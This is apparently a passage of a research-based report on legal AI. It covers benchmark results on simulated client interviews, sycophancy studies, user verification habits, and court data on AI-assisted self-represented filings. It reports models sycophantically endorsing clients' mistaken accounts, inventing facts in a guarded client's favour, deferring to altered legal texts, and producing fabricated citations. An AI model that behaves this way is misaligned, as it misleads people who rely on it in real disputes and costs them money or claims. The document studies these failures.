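- **Dependent:** anxious and deferential, and waits for the lawyer to lead.
- **Withdrawn:** distrustful, with short or evasive answers.
- **Adversarial:** blunt, and objects to questions.

Three other models scored each conversation and memo against the court's version, and none of them scored a model from its own company. On a sample of 422 scoring decisions, they agreed with the majority of human experts 95.5% of the time.

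### What the models missed

GPT-5.5 ranked first among the 26 models tested. The table compares it with an earlier OpenAI model and the highest-ranked models from Google and Anthropic. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the memo mentions | 0.837 | 0.787 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Necessary questions asked | 0.576 | 0.563 | 0.399 | 0.355 |
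| Facts handled correctly | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.531 |
| Legal issues addressed | 0.541 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.348 |
| Legal reasoning (average of the two rows above) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.472 | 0.440 |
| Claims with support | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.841 | 0.873 |

In a typical case with 12 facts, GPT-5.5's memo would mention ten and handle seven correctly. A fact counts as mentioned even if the memo repeats the client's mistake about it, but it counts as handled correctly only if the memo corrects the mistake or warns that the evidence is weak.

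The client is wrong, or can't prove the point, on about eight of the 12 facts. If GPT-5.5, the best model, handled the other four correctly, it corrected only three of the eight. This is a rough estimate because the published averages combine both kinds of fact.

Made-up claims explain little of this, since 93.4% of the claims in GPT-5.5's memos had support in the conversation or the case file. A check for hallucinations would miss most of the problem.

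The published scores stop at GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI's newer models would probably score higher on legal reasoning, where scores rose from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.562 for GPT-5.5 four months later. But the share of necessary questions the models asked barely changed. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon leads Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, where it meets every requirement for a correct answer on 55.77% of questions. That test involves no client, so it doesn't measure whether the model would be better at interviewing one.

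### A well-supported memo on the wrong question

In one of the Chinese cases, an employee believed their employer owed them a larger bonus because it had treated them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 75% of the necessary questions, mentioned 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and addressed none of the legal issues the experts had listed.

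The model assumed that the employee was entitled to a deputy manager's bonus, and its memo concentrated on how to claim it, including time limits and how to preserve evidence. It did not first establish whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, whether job title determined the amount, or whether a figure on a pay slip was a promise to pay. A good memo would have told the employee that the claim would probably fail.

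Zhang and colleagues call it legal sycophancy when a model uses its legal knowledge to support a story it has not tested. They look for it in memos that mention many facts but handle few correctly. But a model that lacks knowledge of employment law would produce the same pattern. Every client in the benchmark was at least partly wrong, so any error that leaves the client's belief in place looks like agreement.

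A cleaner test would also present the dispute with the employer as the client. If the model then supported the employer, it would be agreeing with whoever asked, while if it still supported the employee, it would be getting the law wrong. The difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, but the employee gets bad advice in either case.

### Worse help for deferential and withdrawn clients

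Zhang and colleagues report that the models scored substantially lower with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, both on gathering information and on the legal reasoning that relied on it. Scores with adversarial clients were much closer to those with cooperative clients, perhaps because a client who argues still reveals facts.

In another case, a withdrawn client complained that an online post reporting suspected abuse had damaged a child's reputation and privacy. The client gave evasive answers about whether the post's photo hid the child's face and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, asked only 28.6% of the necessary questions and handled none of the facts correctly. Its memo stated that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the allegation was false. These were guesses in the client's favour, and a client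 who relied on them might have sued someone for an accurate report of abuse.

The worse memos for anxious or guarded clients are a case of unequal quality, like the vaguer answer Fatima got when she forgot to say when she moved out. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because no adviser can use a fact that the client won't reveal. Human lawyers would probably also do worse with withdrawn clients, though Zhang and colleagues did not test them. But the annotators made sure that a lawyer could discover or infer each mistaken belief from the client's other facts. A lawyer who got no answer could still have listed the point as unknown, which Kimi K2.6 failed to do.

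The benchmark compared users by manner, not by demographic group. There would still be a gap between groups if members of one were more often deferential or withdrawn. Zhang and colleagues cite research that victims of abuse may hold back out of shame or fear, and a tenant who worries about her visa might do the same. A counterfactual test that changed only her name would not detect this, because it would give the model the same complete question each time.

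### How closely simulated clients resemble real ones

Most legal tests of language models use facts that experts have tidied up. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that such tests measure the best a model can do, while access to justice depends on how it handles the confused accounts of people without lawyers. DLawBench comes closer to those accounts, but its clients are still artificial.

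Human annotators who read samples of the conversations identified the client's style 96.9% of the time. This confirms that the four styles differ, but styles that are so easy to recognise may be exaggerated. A real client might also mix styles, for example by being open about money and evasive about family. The simulated clients answer consistently, never lie on purpose and never give up halfway through, so they may be easier to interview than real people.

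The withdrawn client is modelled on someone who distrusts a human lawyer. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people disclose more to AI than to other people, so the withdrawn style may be less common among chatbot users. The dependent style may be more common, since many people in the JUSTICE survey wanted comfort as well as information.

Other features of the test make its scores a poor estimate of everyday error rates. All the cases had reached court, and the American ones came only from federal courts, which rarely hear a dispute like Claire's. The models could not search for the law or read documents, which probably lowered their scores. But they had instructions to interview the client and doubt the story, which an ordinary chatbot may lack. The comparison between styles is more reliable than the scores, because the cases and instructions were the same for every style.

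Real consultations would be a better source. In *LeCoDe*, Yuan, Song and colleagues built a test from livestreamed conversations between Chinese lawyers and clients, and found that GPT-4 missed most of the clarifying questions. That model is now several generations old, but the result agrees with the low scores for questioning in DLawBench.

### False claims in official-looking documents

Users may also repeat someone else's mistake. If Claire's landlord writes that "state law allows 60 days" and she pastes the letter into a chatbot, the model can either accept the claim or question it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested a similar problem with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one European Union law affects another, such as whether the first repeals the second. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct legal texts, and then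 with texts the researchers had altered by changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between the laws. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

| Model | From memory | With correct texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The two stronger models scored well below that with altered texts, which means the texts led them to particular wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of the second model, scored 88.4% with correct texts but 35.7% when only a fifth of the material was false.

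Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, but no user was pressing the model to accept the altered texts, so it differs from agreeing with a client. A model that answers from documents is supposed to rely on them over what it learned in training, and doing so usually improved its answers in this test. The model also had no way to look up the genuine law. The test therefore shows the risk of relying on a single unchecked source more clearly than a tendency to agree with users.

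Molfetta and colleagues also argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine, but their figures are mixed. When the texts were false, four of the seven models scored lower on medical questions than on legal ones.

In a case like Claire's, the landlord wrote the document, so a chatbot that accepts the stated deadline without question would favor the landlord, even though neither side asked it to.

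### How agreement affects people in a dispute

Before measuring how a chatbot's agreement affects users, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

In the most realistic of three follow-up experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the person's actions. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

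The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken the effects. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had already reported the results for 1,604 of the 2,405 participants.

These are mostly stated intentions, but some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

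The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The gap could therefore come partly from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also personal, not legal. In a legal dispute, apologizing can be unwise, and a person may be entitled to refuse to back down. The more likely harm is that someone with a weak case becomes too confident to accept a reasonable offer.

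### Arguing a case and advising on its strength

A lawyer also takes the client's side when arguing the case to an opponent or a judge. But before that, the lawyer has to tell the client privately how strong the case is, and American rules of professional conduct require that advice to be candid. A lawyer who only encouraged the client would be failing at this part of the job.

Suppose Claire's landlord missed the deadline because of a hospital stay, which a court would probably accept as a good reason, and now offers the full $1,200. If Claire asks a chatbot to write a letter demanding $2,400, the chatbot can make her best case and leave the landlord to raise the hospital stay. But if she asks whether to accept the offer, the chatbot has to mention the hospital stay.

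The difference could cost her money. Say she has a 10% chance of winning $2,400 in court and would otherwise get $1,000, after a deduction for a stained carpet. Going to court is then worth $1,140 on average before fees (0.1 × $2,400 + 0.9 × $1,000), less than the offer. A chatbot that treated the double claim as certain would lead her to turn down the better option.

In the chat logs that Mohseni and Spanakis sorted, users asked about rights and options about five times as often as they asked for drafting, so most needed candid advice more than advocacy. The memos in DLawBench were also advice to the client, so loyalty does not excuse their one-sidedness. A chatbot can both advise and advocate if it keeps the two separate, for example by drafting the letter Claire wants and then listing the landlord's likely replies outside it.

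A sycophantic chatbot might agree with the landlord just as readily as with Claire. A test that compared how often each got a favourable answer would then show no bias. But the landlord's lawyer can correct the landlord's overconfidence, while Claire may not learn about the weakness in her case until the hearing.

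## Do users and lawyers check the answers?

A wrong answer does no harm if someone catches it before anyone acts on it. Suppose a chatbot gives both lawyers and tenants the wrong deadline in 10% of deposit disputes. If lawyers catch 80% of these errors and tenants catch 20%, a wrong deadline goes unnoticed in 2% of the lawyers' cases and 8% of the tenants'. Tenants are four times as likely to be left with a wrong deadline, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same for both groups.

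Other people are also more likely to catch the errors that lawyers miss than the ones that the public misses. When a lawyer cites an invented case in court, the opponent and the judge both have a reason to look it up. A tenant who wrongly reads that her landlord has 60 days waits, and nobody corrects the answer because nobody else sees it.

Even careful checking misses some errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in court, separates errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, where something is left out. A reader can look up a doubtful citation, but finding an omission means doing the research again. If Fatima's answer leaves out the double claim, she could discover this by reading the whole deposit statute or by comparing her answer with Claire's, but each user sees only their own answer.

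### What Reddit users say they did

Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal matters. The posts came from three forums about law and three about AI products. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing.

Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned checking the output independently. The most common method, in 15 posts, was to compare several models, which one user described as making them "argue with each other". Others consulted official sources or a professional. In 30 posts (19.6%), users asked Reddit to assess the AI's advice while they could still change course. At least 63% of the posts reported neither kind of check.

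The true share of people who checked nothing is probably lower, because people may not mention their checks when they describe what happened. Chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey consulted several other sources on average, which gave them a chance to notice a conflict. But people who never doubted an answer have less reason to post about it.

In the legal forums, 66% of comments discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the technology forums. The legal forums had 26 sceptical comments and 4 supportive ones, while the technology forums had 399 sceptical comments and 579 supportive ones. Technology users often asked whether a post was genuine, but the answer would not show whether the advice was correct.

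About 95% of the comments were in the technology forums, where people examined the law least. Twenty posts drew 82.5% of all comments, and the other 133 averaged about seven each. An error is more likely to be found in a legal forum, but a question posted there may get few replies.

Owens and colleagues also recorded how users said their disputes had turned out.

| Opponent | Posts | Good outcome reported | Bad outcome reported |
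|---|---|---|---|
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |

An opponent's lawyer may do the checking that the user skipped. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. A lawyer would first have checked whether the letter was right about the law. But people also tend to hire lawyers for larger and harder disputes. The difference between the first and last rows is 9 posts out of 18 against 8 out of 31. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

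These outcomes come from stories that nobody verified. The table contains 53 good outcomes and only 5 bad ones, which suggests that people who lost rarely posted. Others may not know that they lost anything. Fatima would report a success if she got her deposit back and never learned of the double claim. The table also has no comparison group of similar people who did not use AI, so we can't tell how many of the 53 would have done as well without it.

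### Whose advice people would act on

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They took 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts to a legal forum, and got one answer to each from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and one from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

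| Experiment | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice to lawyers' advice when they did not know who had written it. When they knew, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Chatbot users know where their answers come from, so the middle row is closest to ordinary use. It suggests that people are about as willing to act on a chatbot's advice as on a lawyer's, even though chatbots make the errors described earlier.

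In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from a language model, they would give the lawyer's the higher rating 59% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so most people could not reliably tell the two apart.

Schneiders and colleagues give examples that show what a reader could miss, though they did not assess whether the advice was correct. In one, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. ChatGPT advised the user to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits generally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

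In another example, the user asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and described what section 5 of that law prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which has a different section 5. Both answers read smoothly, but only the lawyer had questioned the user's account.

The experiments have limits. Three lawyers wrote all the human answers, and each answer was a single paragraph, which is not how lawyers normally advise. The participants had no real dispute at stake. Some people are also much warier than these averages suggest. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent said they would "never rely on it in a legal dispute".

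Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with a newer model. The nearest comparison is Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, in which 16 law professors compared answers to students' contract law questions without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time. Professors can judge whether an answer is right, so their preference is better evidence of quality than a layperson's. But the students' questions didn't have the missing facts and mistaken beliefs found in questions about real disputes.

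### How errors get past lawyers

Lawyers can check answers more easily than the public can, since they have legal databases and know what a sound argument looks like. They also seem to distrust the output. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports a survey of more than 250 legal professionals. Only one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 67% had needed to override or correct it.

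The survey counts only the errors that lawyers noticed. Williams argues that nobody has measured how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written legal work. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from failures that reached a court.

Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and in several cases lawyers told the court they had not had time to check. Written policies do not always help. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, the law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents with hallucinations. The problem also occurs at large firms. The News reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI on the responsible use of AI, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes.

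AI can also introduce errors after the research is finished. Midwest Frontier AI quotes a court memorandum from February 2026 about a brief that a lawyer had shortened with AI to meet a word limit. The lawyer did not notice that the AI had made other changes, and later had to correct the brief by comparing its quotations with the sources. A lawyer who asks a model to trim a brief has to check every quotation again afterward.

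Lawyers usually give these explanations when they face a penalty, so they have a reason to choose a sympathetic one, such as lack of time, even if they just didn't bother to check.

Seeing errors may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Those who had seen fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But the first group could also have seen more fabrications because they checked more.

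### Automation bias and lack of time

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

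Both conditions are common in legal work. Accepting a citation takes no effort, while checking it means finding and reading a decision. Checking is even harder for laypeople, who may not have access to the database that holds the decision.

People also check less when they like the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. If a sycophantic model tells Claire she is certain to win double, it may be wrong, and she is less likely to look for the mistake than if it had told her she would lose.

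*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a single failure rarely proves automation bias. A lawyer who files an invented case may have trusted the model, or may have known the risk and skipped the check to meet a deadline. Prevention depends on the cause, because a lawyer who trusts the model too much needs better information about its errors, while one who is short of time needs a faster way to check.

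Some of the time pressure on lawyers comes from using AI itself, because checking a model's work can take up the time it saved on drafting. Suppose a model saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 20 citations. If each cited case takes nine minutes to find and read, checking them all takes three hours. A lawyer who promised the client a cheaper brief then has to skip some checks or work unpaid.

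Newer models have made checking citations harder because they cite more cases, and less familiar ones. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case from memory but has to look up an obscure one. Liu and colleagues found that other documents had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

### Disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes, but there is little evidence on whether such warnings change behaviour. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The paragraphs had no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. The type of disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

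That measure is doubtful, however, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 for the banner. The study also included no legal advice.

A stronger objection to general disclaimers is that they appear under right and wrong answers alike, so they may make a user more cautious overall but cannot show which answer to check. A warning that appeared only when the model's confidence was low would be more useful, if that confidence were a good guide to accuracy. John and colleagues tested whether it is by asking three chatbots 60 questions on Indian contract law and having them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the questions, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have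 made them sound surer than usual.

### Linked sources

Stronger evidence supports giving users links to sources. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review requests for default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The students had ten minutes per case to decide whether a debt collector had met each legal requirement. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages from the case file. They were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others.

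The trial shows that recommendations with quotations can help, but not how much of the benefit came from the quotations, because no group received recommendations without them. The time limit may also have exaggerated the gain in accuracy, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A student who worked slowly could therefore lose accuracy without making a wrong judgment.

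The students also had 80 minutes of training and the complete file. A tenant who follows a link to a statute has to understand it and know whether another section changes it.

Links to sources help only people who open them, and the people who most need to check them may be the least likely to do so. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but another in which citations increased trust even though the support was weak.

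This is a particular problem in law, where models often cite real authorities for claims those authorities don't support, and a working link to a genuine decision looks reassuring. Quoting the exact passage, as the court assistant did, at least lets the reader compare it with the claim.

### Asking a second model

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI can check citations. They took excerpts from real legal briefs and inserted errors into half of them, such as nonexistent cases, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added some false case summaries that models had written.

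| Checker | Errors it found | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

If a set of documents contained 10 errors, GPT-5 with search would find about 8 and raise about 12 false alarms. Claude would find about 6 and raise 2 false alarms. A lawyer with a good database might prefer GPT-5, since it misses fewer errors and the lawyer can quickly dismiss each false alarm. Someone without a database could not tell the false alarms from the real errors.

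Language models that check citations also need good databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations missing from the free database it searched, apparently because it treated a missing record as a sign that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of them. People who rely on free sources will therefore get more false alarms, and may delete a good argument because of one.

Models are even less reliable as judges of legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models take the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal and had another model grade the written judgments. Its grades often differed from those of the official examiners, who passed none of the models on the written part. A chatbot's approval of another chatbot's legal argument is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound, especially since models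 tend to make the same mistakes.

The citation test also covered only errors in the text, so it doesn't show whether a second model would notice an omission. If Fatima pastes in her first answer and asks whether it is correct, a second chatbot could truthfully say yes without mentioning the double claim. She would be more likely to learn about that claim if she described her dispute from the beginning and asked what she was entitled to.

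## What happens in court to those who rely on the answers?

Since ChatGPT appeared, the share of American federal civil cases that people bring without a lawyer has risen by about half, and more of the paperwork looks AI-written. Complaints that look AI-written cite more law than others do, but courts dismiss them more often. Neither of the two large studies of these cases can show that AI caused the rise or the dismissals.

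### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those filed by prisoners. Self-represented litigants appeared in about 11% of cases each year for nearly two decades, and in 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs, the people who bring a case. They had no lawyer in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over the almost three years after it, the share averaged 16.94%, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter. Both studies relied on federal court records for the same period, so they are not independent evidence of a rise.

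Nearly all the growth came from people who sued. Shah and Levy found that cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,900. In Cohen-Sasson's data, cases brought by lawyers fell by just 3.2%, so there is little sign that people replaced their lawyers with chatbots.

The timing fits a technology that spread gradually. The self-represented share didn't jump when ChatGPT came out, but its growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 3. The differences between types of case fit too. The share rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases, where much of the early work is describing what happened, but hardly changed in intellectual property cases, which need more specialised knowledge.

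In Vermont, Shah and Levy found more direct evidence of AI's role. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their delayed applications. Online groups had shared instructions for these filings. The writer of one guide had drafted the papers with Microsoft Copilot and described paying a lawyer $150 to polish them. Shah and Levy regard these cases as legitimate, so a rise in AI-assisted filing doesn't necessarily mean a rise in bad claims. Vermont is too small to affect the national figures much.

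### How the studies identify AI text

Shah and Levy ran 200 random complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025, and 18% in the first months of 2026.

The sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. The sample probably contained too few self-represented cases, because it came from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for all complaints is higher than 18%.

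Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, using a simpler detector based on three features of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The detector flagged complaints that ranked, on average across these features, above three-quarters of the others. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share flagged in that earlier period. The corrected rate since ChatGPT's release was 13.9% for complaints written from scratch and 4.3% for those written on a court's standard form.

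The flag seems to detect AI use, since all three features appeared together in 2.1% of the complaints written from scratch before ChatGPT and 8.3% of those written after it. But it is unreliable for any single complaint. In the comparison of outcomes below, 17.5% of the complaints were flagged. If 13.9 percentage points of that reflect AI, about one in five flagged complaints would have been flagged without it. The flag also misses people who used a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

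### Why this does not prove that AI caused the rise

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so neither study could compare people who had a chatbot with similar people who did not. Instead, they compared the years before and after its release, but other things also changed in those years. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, though they find the pattern hard to explain without AI.

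According to Cohen-Sasson's figures, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later cases are additional. After correction, 9.8% of complaints of both kinds combined were flagged for visible AI drafting. Even if none of the people who filed them would have sued without AI, they would account for less than a third of the additional cases, by this rough estimate.

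The check is rough because the 9.8% comes from only two broad categories of case. AI could also have led people to go to court in ways the text doesn't show, such as by telling them they had a claim. But the gap means other causes are possible.

### More citations and more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson then compared the outcomes of flagged and unflagged complaints, using only those that self-represented plaintiffs had written from scratch since ChatGPT's release.

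| Measure | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at an early stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, where there was a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row is based on 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 wins in 333, too few to tell whether flagged complaints win more or less often. The gap in dismissals is larger than chance would easily produce. But it comes only from cases that had already ended, 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged, and leaving out ongoing cases could by itself create a gap.

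Suppose a court dismisses half of its cases within six months and takes two years to finish the rest. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases filed three years ago but all of the finished cases filed one year ago, because the others from that year are still open. AI text has become more common each year, so complaints flagged for it are newer on average and would show a higher share of dismissals among finished cases even if courts treated flagged and unflagged complaints identically.

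The comparison also did not adjust for where people sued. In the region that includes Colorado and Utah, 33.3% of complaints were flagged, compared with 14.9% in the region that includes California. If the courts with more AI text also dismiss more cases of every kind, flagged complaints would do worse overall even if the AI text had no effect.

If the gap is real, one possible cause is that AI makes it easier for people to file weaker cases. The effort of writing a complaint used to deter many people, and a lawyer would have turned some away. A chatbot that agrees with the user's story, as models often did in the simulated consultations, removes both obstacles. Consistent with this explanation, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. But newcomers can have good claims, and nobody has yet assessed the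 merits of these cases.

A chatbot may also draft a complaint that reads well but lacks facts. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and citations cannot replace them. An employee who writes that "the defendant engaged in a pattern of unlawful discrimination" and cites ten decisions may fare worse than one who cites none but states what the manager said, on which day and in front of whom. The first employee may know these details but leave them out because the chatbot did not prompt for them.

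Judges may also react badly to AI text. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge with a crowded docket who complained of having "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called 'AI slop'* (Carolino, 2026) describes an Australian insurance case in which the court refused to accept a pleading that the judge found repetitive and confusing. Neither example shows a judge rejecting a sound claim because of its style. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen self-represented people file better pleadings, but also cite invented cases.

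Cohen-Sasson's design cannot separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. A chatbot could fix a complaint that lacks detail by asking for dates and names, but a person with no valid claim needs to be told so before paying the $405 filing fee.

### The case against blaming AI

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for giving too much weight to AI and too little to hardship and politics. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The response also points out that self-representation rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when the economy was weak and chatbots did not exist.

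Debt lawsuits do not explain the recent rise well, because they add defendants and the growth was among plaintiffs. But hardship can also lead people to sue, such as workers who have lost their jobs and cannot pay a lawyer to challenge the dismissal.

As Georgetown Law notes, self-represented filings were already rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the early part of the rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. Shah and Levy used two sets of court records. In the set with the higher figures, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022 and rose to 19.9% by 2025.

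Weaker federal enforcement is a better explanation for new plaintiffs. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had stopped bringing new cases. People these agencies might have helped then had to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the 2025 jump, but the share had already risen by about three points in fiscal year 2024, before the change of government.

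Figures from abroad could help test explanations specific to the United States. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented people to judges in its latest fiscal year, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). American enforcement policy can't explain that rise, but the court did not link it to AI, and two years of figures from one court are weak evidence.

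Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not test it on legal text, and other research found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, which largely answers the first objection because complaints are legal texts. That result is less reassuring about immigrants who write their own complaints, since the sample included few self-represented people. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented people. The evidence for the rise in self-represented cases comes from court records and doesn't depend on a detector.

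### Can outcomes improve while AI-written complaints do worse?

Georgetown Law's strongest point is about case outcomes. Shah and Levy tallied how self-represented cases ended within 180 days of filing. They included only cases old enough to have had the full 180 days, so newer cases did not look worse just because they had had less time.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
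| Dismissed by the court | 60% | 63% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law cites the fall in losses and the rise in settlements but leaves out the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, a small improvement, and Shah and Levy see no clear change in the quality of cases.

Cohen-Sasson's finding can also be true, because it compares two groups of recent complaints with each other, not with earlier ones. The invented figures below match Shah and Levy's totals.

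| Cases | Number | Dismissed or lost | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |
| After, unflagged | 1,240 | 930 | 75% |
| After, flagged | 260 | 213 | 82% |
| After, all | 1,500 | 1,143 | 76% |

The flagged complaints do worse than the rest, but they are a small part of the total, and the rest have improved. Some of the improvement could come from people who used AI in ways that the flag misses, or from people with strong claims that a federal agency would once have pursued. The two studies also covered different types of case and defined dismissal differently, which may explain some of the contrast between their results.

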